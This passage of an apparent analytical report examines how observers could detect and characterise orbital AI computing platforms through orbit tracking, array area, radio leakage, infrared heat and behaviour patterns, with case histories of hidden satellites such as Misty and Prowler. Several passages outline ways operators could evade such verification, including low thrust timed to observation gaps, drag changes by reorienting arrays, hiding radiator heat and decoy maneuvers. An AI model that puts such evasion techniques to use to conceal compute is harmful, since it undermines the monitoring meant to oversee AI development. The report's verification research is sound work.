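At 1 m/s, the fixed-rate method detected maneuvers no more often than it raised false alarms. The version with a separate filter did much better, but it took nearly two hours to detect a maneuver, which may be too late to be useful. Lowering its threshold cut the delay to 52 minutes and raised detections to 96 percent, but also caused false alarms in 22 percent of the first 50 runs without a maneuver. Taking a measurement every 15 minutes instead of every minute reduced detections from 80 to 52 percent.

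Even a 3 percent false alarm rate is a burden for a large network. Each run covered about six hours after a warm-up period, so if the Space Force tracked its roughly 1,000 priority targets this way, it would get about 120 false alarms a day.

Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which ground telescopes detected pushes of only a few centimetres per second in GEO. Those methods rely on the next set of observations, which can come hours or days later, when the effect of a small push is easier to see. After a day, a push of 1 cm/s has moved a geostationary satellite by 2.6 km, or about 15 arcseconds as seen from the ground. Continuous tracking detects maneuvers sooner but is somewhat less sensitive.

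### The least thrust that fits

Observers often have an accurate orbit for a satellite from before a maneuver and a few short tracks from afterwards, with no observations in between. They can look for a burn that connects the two. Many burns might fit, so they usually choose the one that needs the least fuel, on the assumption that operators don't waste it.

*Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (Mao, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes software that tries many combinations of start and end times for a burn. For each combination, it calculates the thrust that best fits the later observations. It discards the poor fits and chooses the burn with the smallest total change in speed. Mao and colleagues tested the method on real burns by two European Earth-observation satellites, using simulated observations from a camera in orbit.

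Sentinel-6A fired its thrusters along its direction of travel for just under nine minutes, gaining 5.168 m/s. Two observation tracks from seven and nine hours later gave an estimate of 5.166 m/s, and a third, more than 16 hours after the burn, also gave the burn's start and end times to within about a minute. These estimates are very accurate, but the test assumed that the orbit before the burn was known without error.

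Sentinel-3A had fired its thrusters sideways. With two tracks, the estimated size of the maneuver was only 6 percent too low, but the estimated time was about 13 hours too early, or almost exactly eight orbits. The timing error fell to two orbits with three tracks and one orbit with four. With five, the estimated time fell within the actual burn. A sideways push at the same point on an earlier lap tilts the orbit in the same way, so only small differences in the later observations can distinguish between the possible burn times.

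The method works less well if it treats a long burn as instantaneous. When Mao and colleagues extended Sentinel-6A's burn to 30 minutes in a simulation, the version that assumed an instantaneous burn failed completely. The version that also estimated the burn's duration calculated the total change in speed to within 0.1 percent.

Sometimes there is only one new sighting, which is too little to calculate an independent orbit. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (Zhou, Armellin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case. It searches the orbits consistent with the old data for the one closest to the new measurement, and flags a maneuver if even that orbit fits badly. In simulations of satellites between the Earth and the Moon, the method was correct in up to 99.33 percent of cases, at least 10 percent better than the alternatives. The paper also reviews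 machine-learning methods. These often do well in tests, but there are few real examples of confirmed maneuvers to train them on, and their answers are hard to explain.

### Low thrust, solar storms and long gaps

Many satellites now use electric thrusters, which are efficient but weak. Starlink satellites maintain their orbits with long, gentle burns, so there may be no sudden change for software to find. If the satellite in the first example gained its 1 cm/s gradually over a day, it would end the day 1.3 km from its predicted position instead of 2.6 km. Thrust that exactly cancels air drag leaves the orbit unchanged. To detect this thrust, an observer would have to notice that the satellite was not sinking as expected, which requires a good estimate of the drag.

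Drag can look like a maneuver. Solar storms heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which often causes ground radar networks to fall behind in their tracking, according to SmallSat News (2026). The medium reference platform loses about 270 m of altitude a day at 600 km if its array faces the direction of travel. If a storm doubled the air's density for a day, the platform would end up about 19 km ahead of its predicted position. A backward push of 7 cm/s would have the same effect. With the array edge-on, the error would be about 0.6 km.

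A geomagnetic storm affects every satellite in the region, so analysts can distinguish its effects from a maneuver by checking whether other satellites have shifted too. This check doesn't help when a single satellite changes its drag by turning. A satellite that turned its array from edge-on to face-on would be about 18 km from its predicted position after a day, without using any propellant.

When there are long gaps between element sets, several maneuvers can look like one, or like none. Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 and withdrew between 15 and 21 October. Adding up the changes between consecutive element sets gives at least 5.7 m/s of maneuvering. Comparing only the first and last sets gives 0.03 m/s, because the satellite returned to almost the same orbit. During the approach there was a 9.5-hour gap between element sets. Based on the earlier set, Cosmos 2612 would have overtaken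 its target and got 100 km ahead, but the later set placed it 3 km behind.

Han and colleagues leave low thrust and long gaps between observations to future work. Mao and colleagues allow for long burns but assume that only one happened between observations. An operator who wanted to make maneuvers hard to measure would use low thrust when a long gap in observations was likely. Observers would probably still notice later that the orbit had changed.

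### A near miss with five hours' notice

In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite, a distance that SpaceX considered safe. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite maneuvered and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. Its operator had not been sharing its planned maneuvers. Stargaze, which uses the star trackers on Starlink satellites as cameras, detected the change and sent out a new prediction. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour of the detection, planning a maneuver that removed the risk.

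If the change was mostly along the other satellite's track, a push of about 17 cm/s could have caused it. Methods based on public element sets can easily detect a push that size, but not quickly enough. The typical interval between sets was over six hours for ICEYE-X36 and eight for Cosmos 2612, so the next set might have appeared after the two satellites had passed each other. SpaceX says ordinary radar tracking would have been too slow. This seems likely for public data, though a radar network that happened to observe the satellite soon after the burn could also have detected the change.

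Maneuvers are so common that most attract no attention. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to the end of May, more than 1,100 a day. The satellites maneuver when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the more usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also complained that some operators, particularly in China and Russia, share their plans too late or not at all. An unannounced maneuver is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something.

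### Luch in the geostationary belt

Maneuvers in GEO are easier to recognize because satellites there normally make only small corrections, every week or two, and rarely move far. Russia's two Luch satellites behave quite differently. Meduza's *From Cold War interceptors to Ukraine* (2026) reports that the American catalogue lists them as LUCH (OLYMP) and LUCH (OLYMP) 2.

The first of these satellites went into orbit on 27 September 2014. It drifted to 54 degrees east, stayed for three months and then began moving along the belt. The Space Review reports that it first visited two Russian communications satellites and later stopped near more than two dozen commercial ones. *Unusual Behavior in GEO* (Roberts, 2022) charts its position from July 2017 to December 2020 and shows a series of moves unusual for a satellite in GEO.

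The United States protested in 2015 after the Russian satellite Luch moved between two Intelsat satellites. In 2018, the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, accused Russia of trying to intercept signals from the French-Italian military satellite Athena-Fidus, according to United24 Media's *Russian Spy Satellite Luch Destroyed by Space Debris, Analysts Say*.

The second Luch spent from June 2024 to February 2025 at 1 degree west, an average of 20 km from Intelsat 10-02. *Update on Luch Olymp 2* (2025), by the commercial tracker Kratos, puts the start of its departure at about 19:00 UTC on 6 February, when the distance between the two satellites began to grow quickly. By 14 February the Luch was at 16.2 degrees east and drifting by 3.1 degrees (about 2,300 km) a day. At that speed it would have got there in under six days, so it probably started more slowly and then fired its thrusters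 again.

A drift of 3.1 degrees a day requires a total velocity change of about 9 m/s and puts the satellite roughly 240 km below the belt. In Han and colleagues' simulation, continuous tracking detected velocity changes of 10 m/s within about five minutes. Any network that observed the area the next day would also have detected that the satellite had gone. But Kratos could not say where the satellite was going, because it had not yet begun to brake. Once a satellite is drifting, observers can calculate when it will pass each of its neighbours but not which one it will stop beside.

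### Maneuvers expected of a computing platform

A computing platform in low orbit would maneuver mostly to maintain its altitude and avoid collisions. Its large array increases drag, so it would need more frequent reboosts than a compact satellite in the same orbit. Suppose the medium platform has to stay within 1 km of its planned altitude of 600 km. If the array always faced the direction of travel, the platform would have to climb 1 km about every four days, changing its velocity by 0.54 m/s each time. If it flew edge-on in a dawn-dusk orbit, it could go about four months between reboosts.

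Most platforms outside dawn-dusk orbits would be somewhere in between. An array that follows the Sun faces the direction of travel for only part of each orbit, so its average drag is at most about two-thirds of the face-on value. Altitude matters more, because the air at 400 km is very roughly 20 to 30 times denser than at 600 km. At 400 km, a face-on array would lower the platform's orbit by several kilometres a day.

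A 1 km reboost is ten times the jump that Jankovic used to identify maneuvers, so anyone with public element sets could detect it. But it would not look unusual, since other satellites with large arrays also need reboosts. Continuous electric thrust would make reboosts unnecessary. The medium platform would need only about 2 millinewtons, which a small electric engine could easily provide.

The large platform has the same ratio of area to mass and would sink at the same rate, but it weighs about 140 tons. With the array face-on at 600 km, it would use about 2.5 tons of chemical propellant a year, or about 0.4 tons with an electric engine. It might therefore need tanker visits as well as the deliveries needed to build it.

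Cosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 suggests how such visits would look in public data. *Checkmate?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that four Russian satellites moved into ICEYE-X36's orbital plane in May, so the first step was visible five months before the close approach.

| Date in 2026 | What Cosmos 2612 did | Minimum change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 May | Tilted its orbit by 0.89 degrees to match the target's plane | 117 m/s |
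| 30 September | Climbed 47 km, so that the target gained a full lap on it every six and a half days | 25.5 m/s |
| 7 October | Made a small correction to its plane | 4.0 m/s |
| 10–12 October | Descended to the target's altitude, about 450 km behind it | 26.8 m/s |
| 15–21 October | Approached, stayed within 5 km for 41 hours and withdrew | 5.7 m/s |

A spacecraft making a delivery to a computing platform could launch directly into the platform's orbital plane and avoid the largest of these maneuvers. It would still have to catch up with the platform, match its orbit and approach slowly, which would probably take hours to days. Public element sets would show most of this, unless the Space Force withheld the orbits.

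They would not show the docking itself. Buitrago Montenegro could establish that the two satellites came within 0.79 km, but not whether they touched. In a delivery, the visiting spacecraft would stay attached, and sensors would soon detect one object where there had been two. The combined object would have a different area-to-mass ratio and probably a stronger radar echo, and a radar or satellite image could confirm the connection.

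The visits would not reveal that the platform was a computer, because the same rendezvous techniques can support satellite servicing and surveillance (Samson, 2026, *Russian Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*). But at 20 tons per delivery, the large platform would need seven launches to the same point in orbit. Few objects other than space stations have received that many visits, so analysts would want to know what was being built.

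## Working out what a satellite is doing

Working out what a satellite is doing means finding out whether it is working, how much power it could use, how much it is using, and what for. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for the others. For example, the size of a solar array limits the power available but doesn't show whether the computer is on. The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of evidence can show with existing sensors.

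| Evidence | Is it working? | How much power could it use? | How much is it using? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array area | No | Yes, to within tens of percent | Only a maximum | Rarely |
| Radio signals | Often | No | No | Sometimes |
| Heat | Sometimes | No | Not routinely | No |
| Behaviour over time | Usually | No | No | Sometimes |

### Power and computing from array area

A solar-powered satellite can't use more power on average than its array supplies. Batteries let it use more for a while, but the array has to recharge them afterwards.

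If analysts measure the medium reference platform's array at 330 square metres from an image, they can use that area to estimate how much computing the platform could do, as the table shows. The table assumes the platform uses the hardware in Nvidia's GB300 rack, which holds 72 accelerators (processors for AI) and draws up to 140 kW, or 1.94 kW per accelerator including the supporting electronics.

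| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the array | 1,360 W per square metre | 449 kW |
| Electricity | 300 W per square metre | 99 kW |
| Accelerators | 1.94 kW each | 51 |
| Peak computing | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, at 16-bit precision | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| Training in a year | 40 percent of peak, without a break | 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The medium platform would need about six years to do that many, and the large one about three weeks.

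The estimate of electric power is fairly reliable. At the 250 W per square metre reported for SpaceX's AI1, the array would supply 83 kW, while 30 percent efficient cells with no losses from gaps, wiring or ageing would supply 135 kW. If the satellite spent a third of each orbit in shadow, its average power would fall by a third. The later steps are less reliable.

A large solar array may power something other than computing. *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (Foster, Chokshi and colleagues, 2024) cites SpaceX filings that list an array of 2.8 by 8.1 m for each second-generation Starlink satellite. That would supply about 6.8 kW, enough for three or four GB300 accelerators, so ten thousand such satellites could run about 35,000. An analyst who looked only at array area would mistake Starlink for a very large data centre, although its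 satellites presumably use most of that power for communications. Radars and electric thrusters also need large arrays.

Analysts can rule some of these out. Radars and radio transmitters need antennas, which an image can show, and their signals are usually easy to detect. A transmitter also needs less radiator area than a computer, because it emits part of its power as radio waves. A satellite with a large array, large radiators, no large antenna and little radio output would have few plausible functions besides computing, although a high-power laser would fit the same description.

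The computer may also be idle, so an array indicates only the most a platform could do in a year, and the actual amount could be as low as zero.

Computing capacity also depends on the type of chip. The same 99 kW could run about 78 of Nvidia's older H100s, which would have around 60 percent of the GB300s' peak performance at 16-bit precision. The gap is wider at the lower precision that many models use to answer queries. The GB300s could do about five times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100s could do 8-bit ones, and the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. To set a safe upper limit on capacity, an analyst would have to assume the most efficient chips available, and raise the limit if a visiting spacecraft could have replaced them.

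All these problems except better chips make the true computing power lower than the estimate. A nuclear reactor would make it higher by giving the platform more power than its array supplies.

### Listening for radio signals

A satellite that transmits has power, so radio is often the quickest way to tell whether it is working. Hobbyists can work out an orbit with a single receiver, and several receivers can locate a transmitter by timing. The receivers record the same signal, and software shifts one recording against another until the two line up. If the shift is τ seconds, the satellite is cτ farther from one receiver than from the other, where c is the speed of light. A shift of a millionth of a second corresponds to 300 m. Four receivers give three independent differences, which is enough to calculate a position.

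Radio telescopes can observe the whole sky at once. *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* used two prototype stations of the SKA-Low telescope in Western Australia, each with 256 antennas in an area less than 40 m across. The researchers made 1.6 million images from almost 20 days of observations, in narrow frequency bands between 73 and 325 MHz. They subtracted from each image one taken 40 seconds earlier, which removed most natural radio sources and left fast-moving objects. They then compared the paths of these objects with publicly available orbits.

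Researchers identified 152 satellites. To check the method, they added artificial signals from 100 satellites to one set of images. The software recovered about 93 percent of the passes and misidentified fewer than 1 percent.

At least ten passes in the survey matched no public orbit. Most of the survey's detections came from satellites' own transmissions, and debris doesn't transmit, so the unmatched objects were more likely to be working satellites, perhaps with withheld orbits, than debris.

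One signal appeared to come from a Pegasus rocket stage launched in 1993, which should no longer have been able to transmit. Amateur observers had already traced the same signal to OXP-1, a small satellite launched that year. A comparison of radar cross-sections suggests that the two objects' numbers are swapped in the catalogue, an error that decades of tracking alone had not revealed.

A signal doesn't prove that anyone is still operating the satellite. The survey detected two long-retired satellites, SOLRAD 7B (launched in 1965) and OSCAR 11 (launched in 1984). Sunlight on their solar cells was probably enough to power the transmitters. HAMSAT, a retired satellite whose batteries had failed, was detectable on a sunlit pass but not on one in the Earth's shadow.

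Satellite electronics also leak unintended radio waves. The prototype stations detected some newer Starlink satellites at 160 MHz, which is not one of their communication frequencies. The satellites were 532 km away, and each radiated the equivalent of only about 2.6 millionths of a watt. The same team's later survey, described in Physics World's *Starlink satellite emissions interfere with radio astronomy*, identified 703 satellites at 150.8 MHz, a frequency meant to be reserved for radio astronomy. The earlier survey had found none at that frequency in about two hours of listening.

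A satellite that switched off its radios might still be detectable by radio emissions leaking from its electronics. This could show that the electronics were running, but estimating their computing load from the strength of the leak would require knowing how well the operator had shielded the hardware. It can also be hard to tell which satellite a leak comes from. *Measurement of Satellite Emissions in the 1400 MHz to 1427 MHz* (2026) names errors in public orbit data as one of the difficulties.

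#### The Starshield signals

In autumn 2025 Scott Tilley, an amateur radio astronomer in British Columbia, found signals from the US government's Starshield satellites. He had accidentally selected the wrong antenna and band, according to Michigan Public's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal* (2025). The band, 2025 to 2110 MHz, is for sending signals up to satellites, so he expected to hear nothing from space. He compared his recording with the orbits that hobbyists publish for secret satellites, and it matched Starshield.

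Tilley's paper, *Detection of Strong S-Band Emissions from the Starshield Constellation*, reports signals tens of megahertz wide. Their changes in frequency matched satellites circling Earth 14.97 times a day in orbits tilted by about 70 degrees. He detected 170, later 171, of the 193 known Starshield satellites, according to Space4Peace's *US spy satellites built by SpaceX send signals in the “wrong direction”*.

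One person with home equipment showed that nearly 90 percent of the satellites in a classified network were transmitting. He relied on other hobbyists' telescope observations for the orbits. The satellites' owner, orbits and frequency were known, but the purpose of the signals was still unclear when Michigan Public reported them.

#### Laser links and traffic

Laser links are much harder to overhear than radio links because their beams are narrower. A beam of wavelength λ from an aperture of width D spreads by an angle of roughly λ/D. At a distance of 1,000 km, a 1 m dish transmitting at 12 GHz (a wavelength of 2.5 cm) produces a beam about 25 km wide. An infrared laser with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres and a 10 cm aperture produces one about 16 m wide at the same distance, covering an area roughly 2.6 million times smaller. A laser link between two satellites also normally does not point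 at the ground.

Radio antennas leak energy far outside the main beam. Foster and colleagues detected the radar on NASA's CloudSat satellite with the South Pole Telescope, 1,264 km away, although the radar pointed straight down and the telescope was about 50 degrees outside its beam. A laser's optics scatter some light too, but an observer would have to distinguish it from sunlight reflected by the rest of the satellite.

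Even an observer who could measure a platform's traffic would learn little about its computing. Suppose the medium platform answered text queries with a model that needed 200 billion operations per token (a word or part of one). Running at 40 percent of its peak computing rate, the platform would produce about 250,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 8 megabits a second, about as much as one high-definition video stream. An ordinary communications satellite carries far more data while doing much less computing.

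Training a model can need even less contact with the ground. At 10 gigabits a second, an operator could send up 60 terabytes of text in about 13 hours, and the platform could train on it for months. Several satellites training one model would exchange much more data, but mostly by laser.

### Measuring heat

It is difficult to use infrared sensors to measure how much power a satellite's computer uses, because the total heat leaving the satellite hardly changes with the computer's workload. The satellite absorbs about the same amount of sunlight whether the computer is busy or idle. When the computer is busy, the solar array converts some of that energy into electricity, which the computer turns into heat and the radiators release. When the computer is idle, that energy stays in the array and warms it instead.

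For the medium platform, assume that the array absorbs 80 percent of the sunlight and has an emissivity of 0.8 on both sides. With the computer idle, it would settle at about 331 K (58 °C). Drawing 300 W per square metre would cool it to 305 K (32 °C). The radiators would run at 300 K under load. In low orbit, with only the Earth's infrared radiation to warm them, they would fall to about 177 K when idle. The platform's brightness at a wavelength of 10 micrometres would change as follows when the computer went from idle to full load:

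| What the observer sees | Change in infrared brightness |
|---|---|
| Only the array | 31 percent fainter |
| Only the radiators | 28 times brighter |
| Both, at the same angle | 6 percent fainter |

A sensor that registers the platform as a single point could easily miss a 6 percent change. *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects* (Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a model of a small satellite in GEO. As the power flowing from the satellite's panels to its body rose to 1 kW, the temperature difference between them fell from 90 K to about 20 K. Viewed from some directions, however, the satellite's overall temperature changed by only a few kelvin.

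#### What infrared sensors have measured

Most tracking sensors are radars or visible-light telescopes. The main exception in the published literature is the US Air Force's 3.6 m telescope on Maui, the Advanced Electro-Optical System. *Broadband Array Spectrograph System (BASS) thermal IR observations of Low Earth Orbit* (Skinner, Russell and colleagues, 2017) describes infrared observations of objects in low and geostationary orbits, in sunlight and in the Earth's shadow. Catsamas and colleagues summarize earlier work from Maui, in which ten geostationary satellites had temperatures of 320 to 490 K. The researchers suspected that hot transmitters facing the Earth caused the highest readings. Another satellite was cooler after its retirement, at 260 to 320 K, than when it was working, but it was probably also tumbling, which changed the surfaces in view.

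Satellites have also measured objects in orbit at infrared wavelengths. The American Midcourse Space Experiment found that objects in shadow were cooler than those in sunlight, but couldn't distinguish satellites from rocket stages by temperature. NASA's astronomy satellite WISE recorded many geostationary satellites by chance while mapping the sky in four infrared bands for ten months (Lee, Seitzer and colleagues, 2016, *Infrared Photometry of GEO Spacecraft with WISE*).

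Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues, in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, compared one WISE observation with temperature records from the satellite's operator. The two agreed within the margin of error, and the temperature showed that a heater was on, so the satellite had power. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers knew from the operator's records what to expect.

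A satellite's heat is easier to detect than to interpret. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) calculates that a large infrared telescope on the ground could detect a satellite 2,000 km up in a single short exposure. But operators try to keep a satellite's interior at a nearly constant temperature, which makes changes in activity harder to notice.

NASA tried to use heat to find out whether a satellite was working after losing contact with IMAGE, a science satellite, in December 2005. The telescope on Maui measured its temperature as 250 K at the start of an observation and 310 K at the end. NASA's *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Presentation* (2006) compares this with two predictions, each uncertain by 5 K:

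| State of the satellite | Predicted at start | Predicted at end |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 260 K | 306 K |
| Alive, in a low-power safe mode | 258 K | 303 K |

The review board called the comparison inconclusive. The solar cells covered about nine times as much area as the radiators and dominated the signal. NASA also sent commands to turn up the heaters and change the satellite's spin, hoping to detect a response with the telescope. But bad weather on Maui ruined all nine follow-up observations before the board reported.

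In January 2018 Tilley was looking for a secret American satellite called Zuma when his receiver picked up an unexpected radio signal. A program that calculates orbits from changes in a signal's frequency matched it to IMAGE, according to Space Weather Archive's *Long Dead NASA Spacecraft Wakes Up*. NASA then received data from the satellite, more than twelve years after its last contact. Nobody knows when IMAGE started transmitting again, because the project stopped listening after 2007.

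#### Telling a busy computer from an idle one

Routine tracking networks probably could not tell whether the medium platform's computer was busy. The Maui brightness measurements were accurate to between 4 and 10 percent, so that telescope might notice the array becoming 31 percent fainter, but not a 6 percent change in the total. Observers would also have to allow for changes in viewing angle between passes. In *High-Fidelity Simulation of Dynamic Thermal Satellite Signatures with MuSES*, Demars, Packard and colleagues attribute the limited use of thermal infrared to insensitive sensors and a lack of practical tools for modelling how satellites heat and cool.

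Measuring at several wavelengths can separate the array's heat from the radiators' heat. Caddy and colleagues calculate that an orbiting telescope like WISE, but with eight filters, could detect temperature differences of about 10 °C in roughly five minutes. The change in the medium platform would be much larger, so such a telescope could probably detect it, but theirs is still a concept.

Observers can also look for signs of computing while a satellite is in the Earth's shadow, where the solar array cools quickly but a computer running on batteries keeps the radiators warm. They would rarely have this chance with a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which spends little time in shadow.

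An operator could make an idle computer look busy by using surplus power from the solar array to heat the radiators. Making a busy computer look idle is harder, because the satellite still has to radiate the heat. The operator would have to keep the radiators turned away from every infrared sensor, which is easier when there are only a few.

### Patterns of behaviour

Pattern-of-life analysis identifies a satellite's normal routine and any departures from it. Analysts compile a history of the satellite's orbit, maneuvers, brightness and radio signals, then compare it with the histories of satellites whose functions they know. Software can divide the history into phases such as drifting, holding position and approaching another satellite, and flag behavior that is unusual for that satellite or its type.

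Regular corrections to a satellite's orbit are often good evidence that it is working, because they require power, propellant and control. If the corrections stop and the satellite begins to tumble, it has probably failed. But a satellite can keep its orbit while its main payload is broken or switched off.

A satellite's movements reveal most about its purpose when its job depends on a place or another object. An imaging satellite may adjust its orbit to pass over the same ground at regular intervals, and a broadcasting satellite stays at one longitude for years. Russia's Luch satellites stopped beside one communications satellite after another, which made it plausible that they were intercepting signals. Their movements did not show what they recorded.

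A computing satellite could run the same program over any country and would have no reason to visit other satellites. It would probably stay in a dawn-dusk orbit with regular reboosts, but this is also common among radar satellites, which use that orbit for the same steady sunlight. If it never transmitted radar pulses, analysts could rule out a radar satellite, but they would still be inferring its purpose mostly from what it didn't do.

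A group of platforms might be easier to recognize. Satellites training one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, which is easier if they fly close together. Dozens of satellites with large arrays and radiators in a tight formation would be unusual, and holding the formation would require frequent small maneuvers. Public orbital data could show the grouping, though not the exact distances between close neighbours. Satellites answering separate queries would not need to stay together, so a scattered fleet could do a great deal of computing without flying in formation.

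## Satellites that were hidden or disguised

In 2025 the Ars Technica reporter Stephen Clark interviewed Colonel Raj Agrawal, who was in the final weeks of a two-year command of Mission Delta 2, the Space Force unit that keeps the American catalogue. Clark (2025) wrote in *The military’s squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert* that "you can't hide in low-Earth orbit." Agrawal likewise said that the military eventually knows where everything is.

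The claim rests on three premises: every satellite reflects enough radio waves or sunlight to be detected, enough sensors are searching, and someone compares the detections with what owners have announced. The first two hold up well today for a large object in LEO. The third depends on people, who may be slow, busy or unwilling to talk.

Agrawal added some qualifications in the other half of the interview, Clark (2025), *Ars spoke with the military's chief orbital traffic cop*. Nobody sees orbit directly, he said, so when his unit's data is missing or late, everyone's knowledge of what is there is incomplete. He also said the military doesn't need to see everything all the time and has a list of 2,000 to 2,200 objects of high interest. New objects can reach the public catalogue late because commanders first decide whether they pose a risk. Most commercial trackers are in the United States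 or allied countries and, as Clark notes, release information only about Chinese and Russian satellites. Outsiders would therefore depend mainly on hobbyists for information about a secret American satellite.

### Misty

The space shuttle Atlantis released a secret satellite on 1 March 1990. Richelson (2002), in *The Wizards of Langley*, a history of the CIA's science directorate, identifies it as Misty, an imaging satellite designed to be hard to detect. The Reagan administration had decided on a stealth satellite programme in 1983, when Soviet anti-satellite weapons were a serious worry. CIA analysts judged that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track Misty. But the project was so secret that its engineers did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, which had experience tracking satellites and might have disagreed.

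Amateur observers found Misty anyway. Russell Eberst, Daniel Karcher and Pierre Neirinck in Europe and Ted Molczan in Canada worked out an orbit of about 795 by 810 km, tilted 65 degrees to the equator, which matched no other American military satellite. According to AmericaSpace's *Now You See It* (2015), Misty at first reached magnitude -1, which is brighter than any star in the night sky except Sirius.

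Two weeks after launch, Misty seemed to have broken into five pieces. American and Soviet sources reported a malfunction and expected the satellite to burn up within weeks. The Pentagon's reply suggested that the pieces were discarded covers, according to AmericaSpace's *The Story of the Vanishing Satellite* (2020). Richelson leaves open whether the apparent explosion was a trick or just discarded hardware. Amateur observers lost the satellite, found it again in October and lost it for good around November. In 2000, an observer concluded from old American orbital data that Misty had been in an orbit of about 726 by 742 km in May 1995.

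It is hard to tell how much of this was due to stealth. Misty may have become much fainter, or it may have changed its orbit when few people were watching. Supercluster describes Molczan's network as small. Its members had no radar, and the shuttle's unusual northerly route kept them from seeing the satellite's release. If the 2000 analysis is right, an American sensor detected the satellite in 1995, but for five years nobody outside government recognized its orbit in the data.

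### Prowler

Atlantis flew another secret mission on 15 November 1990. The United States acknowledged deploying one satellite, which analysts believe was a communications relay. Molczan (2011) argues in *Unknown GEO Object 2000-653A / 90007 Identified as Prowler* that the crew also released Prowler, a satellite meant to approach and inspect Soviet satellites in GEO without their owner noticing. The United States has never acknowledged Prowler, even under one of its usual cover names.

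The American catalogue attributes two rocket stages to the relay, although satellites of that type used only one. Molczan thinks the extra stage carried Prowler, and that the military listed the stage because somebody might otherwise have found it and asked where it came from. *Prowler Satellite*, a summary of Molczan's work on a hobbyist website, adds that the crew seems to have timed the release to avoid a Soviet listening station in Cuba.

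On 31 July 1998 Ed Cannon, an amateur in Austin, Texas, saw an unknown object in GEO flashing to about magnitude 3 every 46 seconds. Observers soon lost it, and Cannon came across it again in June 2000 but did not recognize it. Over the next decade, hobbyists and the Russian-led telescope network ISON found more than 150 bright objects whose orbits the United States had not published. By early 2010 they had accounted for every satellite and rocket stage that any country acknowledged sending to GEO, which left nine bright objects unexplained, including Cannon's.

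Elimination alone therefore left nine candidates. Brightness doesn't narrow them down much. The object's average brightness, adjusted for distance and angle, matched that of 40 satellites of the model on which Prowler was reportedly based to within 0.1 magnitude, but Molczan concedes that quite a few other satellites and rocket stages are similarly bright. The orbit is better evidence. The object drifts slowly back and forth between 73 and 136 degrees west, out of sight of most of Russia. Of 43 identified objects that drift around the same point, 42 are satellites and one is a rocket stage. When Molczan calculated the orbit back to November 1990, its plane nearly coincided with those of five Soviet satellites that entered service in the second half of that year.

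Molczan calls the case strong but circumstantial, and expects certainty only if the United States declassifies Prowler or someone sends a satellite to inspect the object. The name came from NBC News, which revealed Prowler's existence in 2004, and a private source told Molczan which model of satellite it was. According to SatTrackCam (2011), Cannon probably found the satellite only after its working life had ended, so the stealth may have worked for the whole mission. Nobody has said publicly whether the Soviet or Russian military detected it.

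### Satellites listed as debris

Analysts can easily mistake a small satellite for a scrap of metal because routine tracking gives them only positions. The Space Review's *Dancing in the dark redux* explains that other sensors can measure size and shape, but they may belong to another organization, or their operators may first need to know which object is which. Analysts therefore call new objects "Object A", "Object B" and so on until they can tell them apart.

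In December 2013 Russia announced that it had launched three military communications satellites. The Americans catalogued a fifth object from the launch, in addition to the three satellites and the rocket's upper stage, and in January they labelled it debris from the stage. In May 2014 Russia called its newest military satellite Cosmos 2495, when the next number should have been 2492. Bob Christy, who runs a website on space launches, then found a Russian filing to the United Nations that listed a fourth satellite from the December launch, Cosmos 2491. The American catalogue had adopted that name for the object by 4 August.

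The same thing happened with the launch of 23 May 2014, and this time maneuvers revealed that the extra object, 2014-28E, was a satellite. American orbital data showed a first maneuver between 29 and 31 May, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-2499*. By mid-June, hobbyists were reporting that the object was changing its orbit to match that of the upper stage that had carried it. Russia registered it with the United Nations on 12 August, but by 30 September the American catalogue had named it as debris. The name went back to "Object E" two days later and changed to Cosmos 2499 (Kosmos-2499 in the Russian spelling) on 22 October. In November the satellite passed within about 600 m of the upper stage.

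Russia announced fewer satellites than it had launched in both cases, but American analysts were the ones who labeled Cosmos 2499 as debris. The mistake was understandable because the object was at most about 30 cm across. The timing is harder to explain, because the label appeared four months after the object's first maneuver and the Americans' own data contained evidence of that maneuver.

#### TJS-3 and its companion

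China launched TJS-3 towards GEO in December 2018 and described it as a communications test satellite. The US military catalogued a second object from the launch as its apogee kick motor, a detachable engine that some satellites use to reach their final orbit. A used motor should drift and tumble, but this object maneuvered into a position near TJS-3, and the American company AGI found that its brightness was consistent with a stabilized object, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). The foundation takes this as a sign that the object was a working satellite. Russia also seems to have been interested in the pair, because its first Luch satellite came within 30 km of them in February 2019.

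Defense One's *'Fast movers'* (2024) treats the companion as a real motor with fuel left over, and describes its next move as a decoy maneuver. TJS-3 left its position when telescopes were likely to lose it, and an observer who looked again would have found the companion there instead. Defense One estimates that this could have given TJS-3 a few days without monitoring. The article doesn't show that any tracking network was fooled. Two later Chinese satellites, Shijian-21 and Shijian-23, also had companions that the United States listed as kick motors. SpaceNews reported that Shijian-21's companion stayed beside it, although operators normally move a used motor out of the way.

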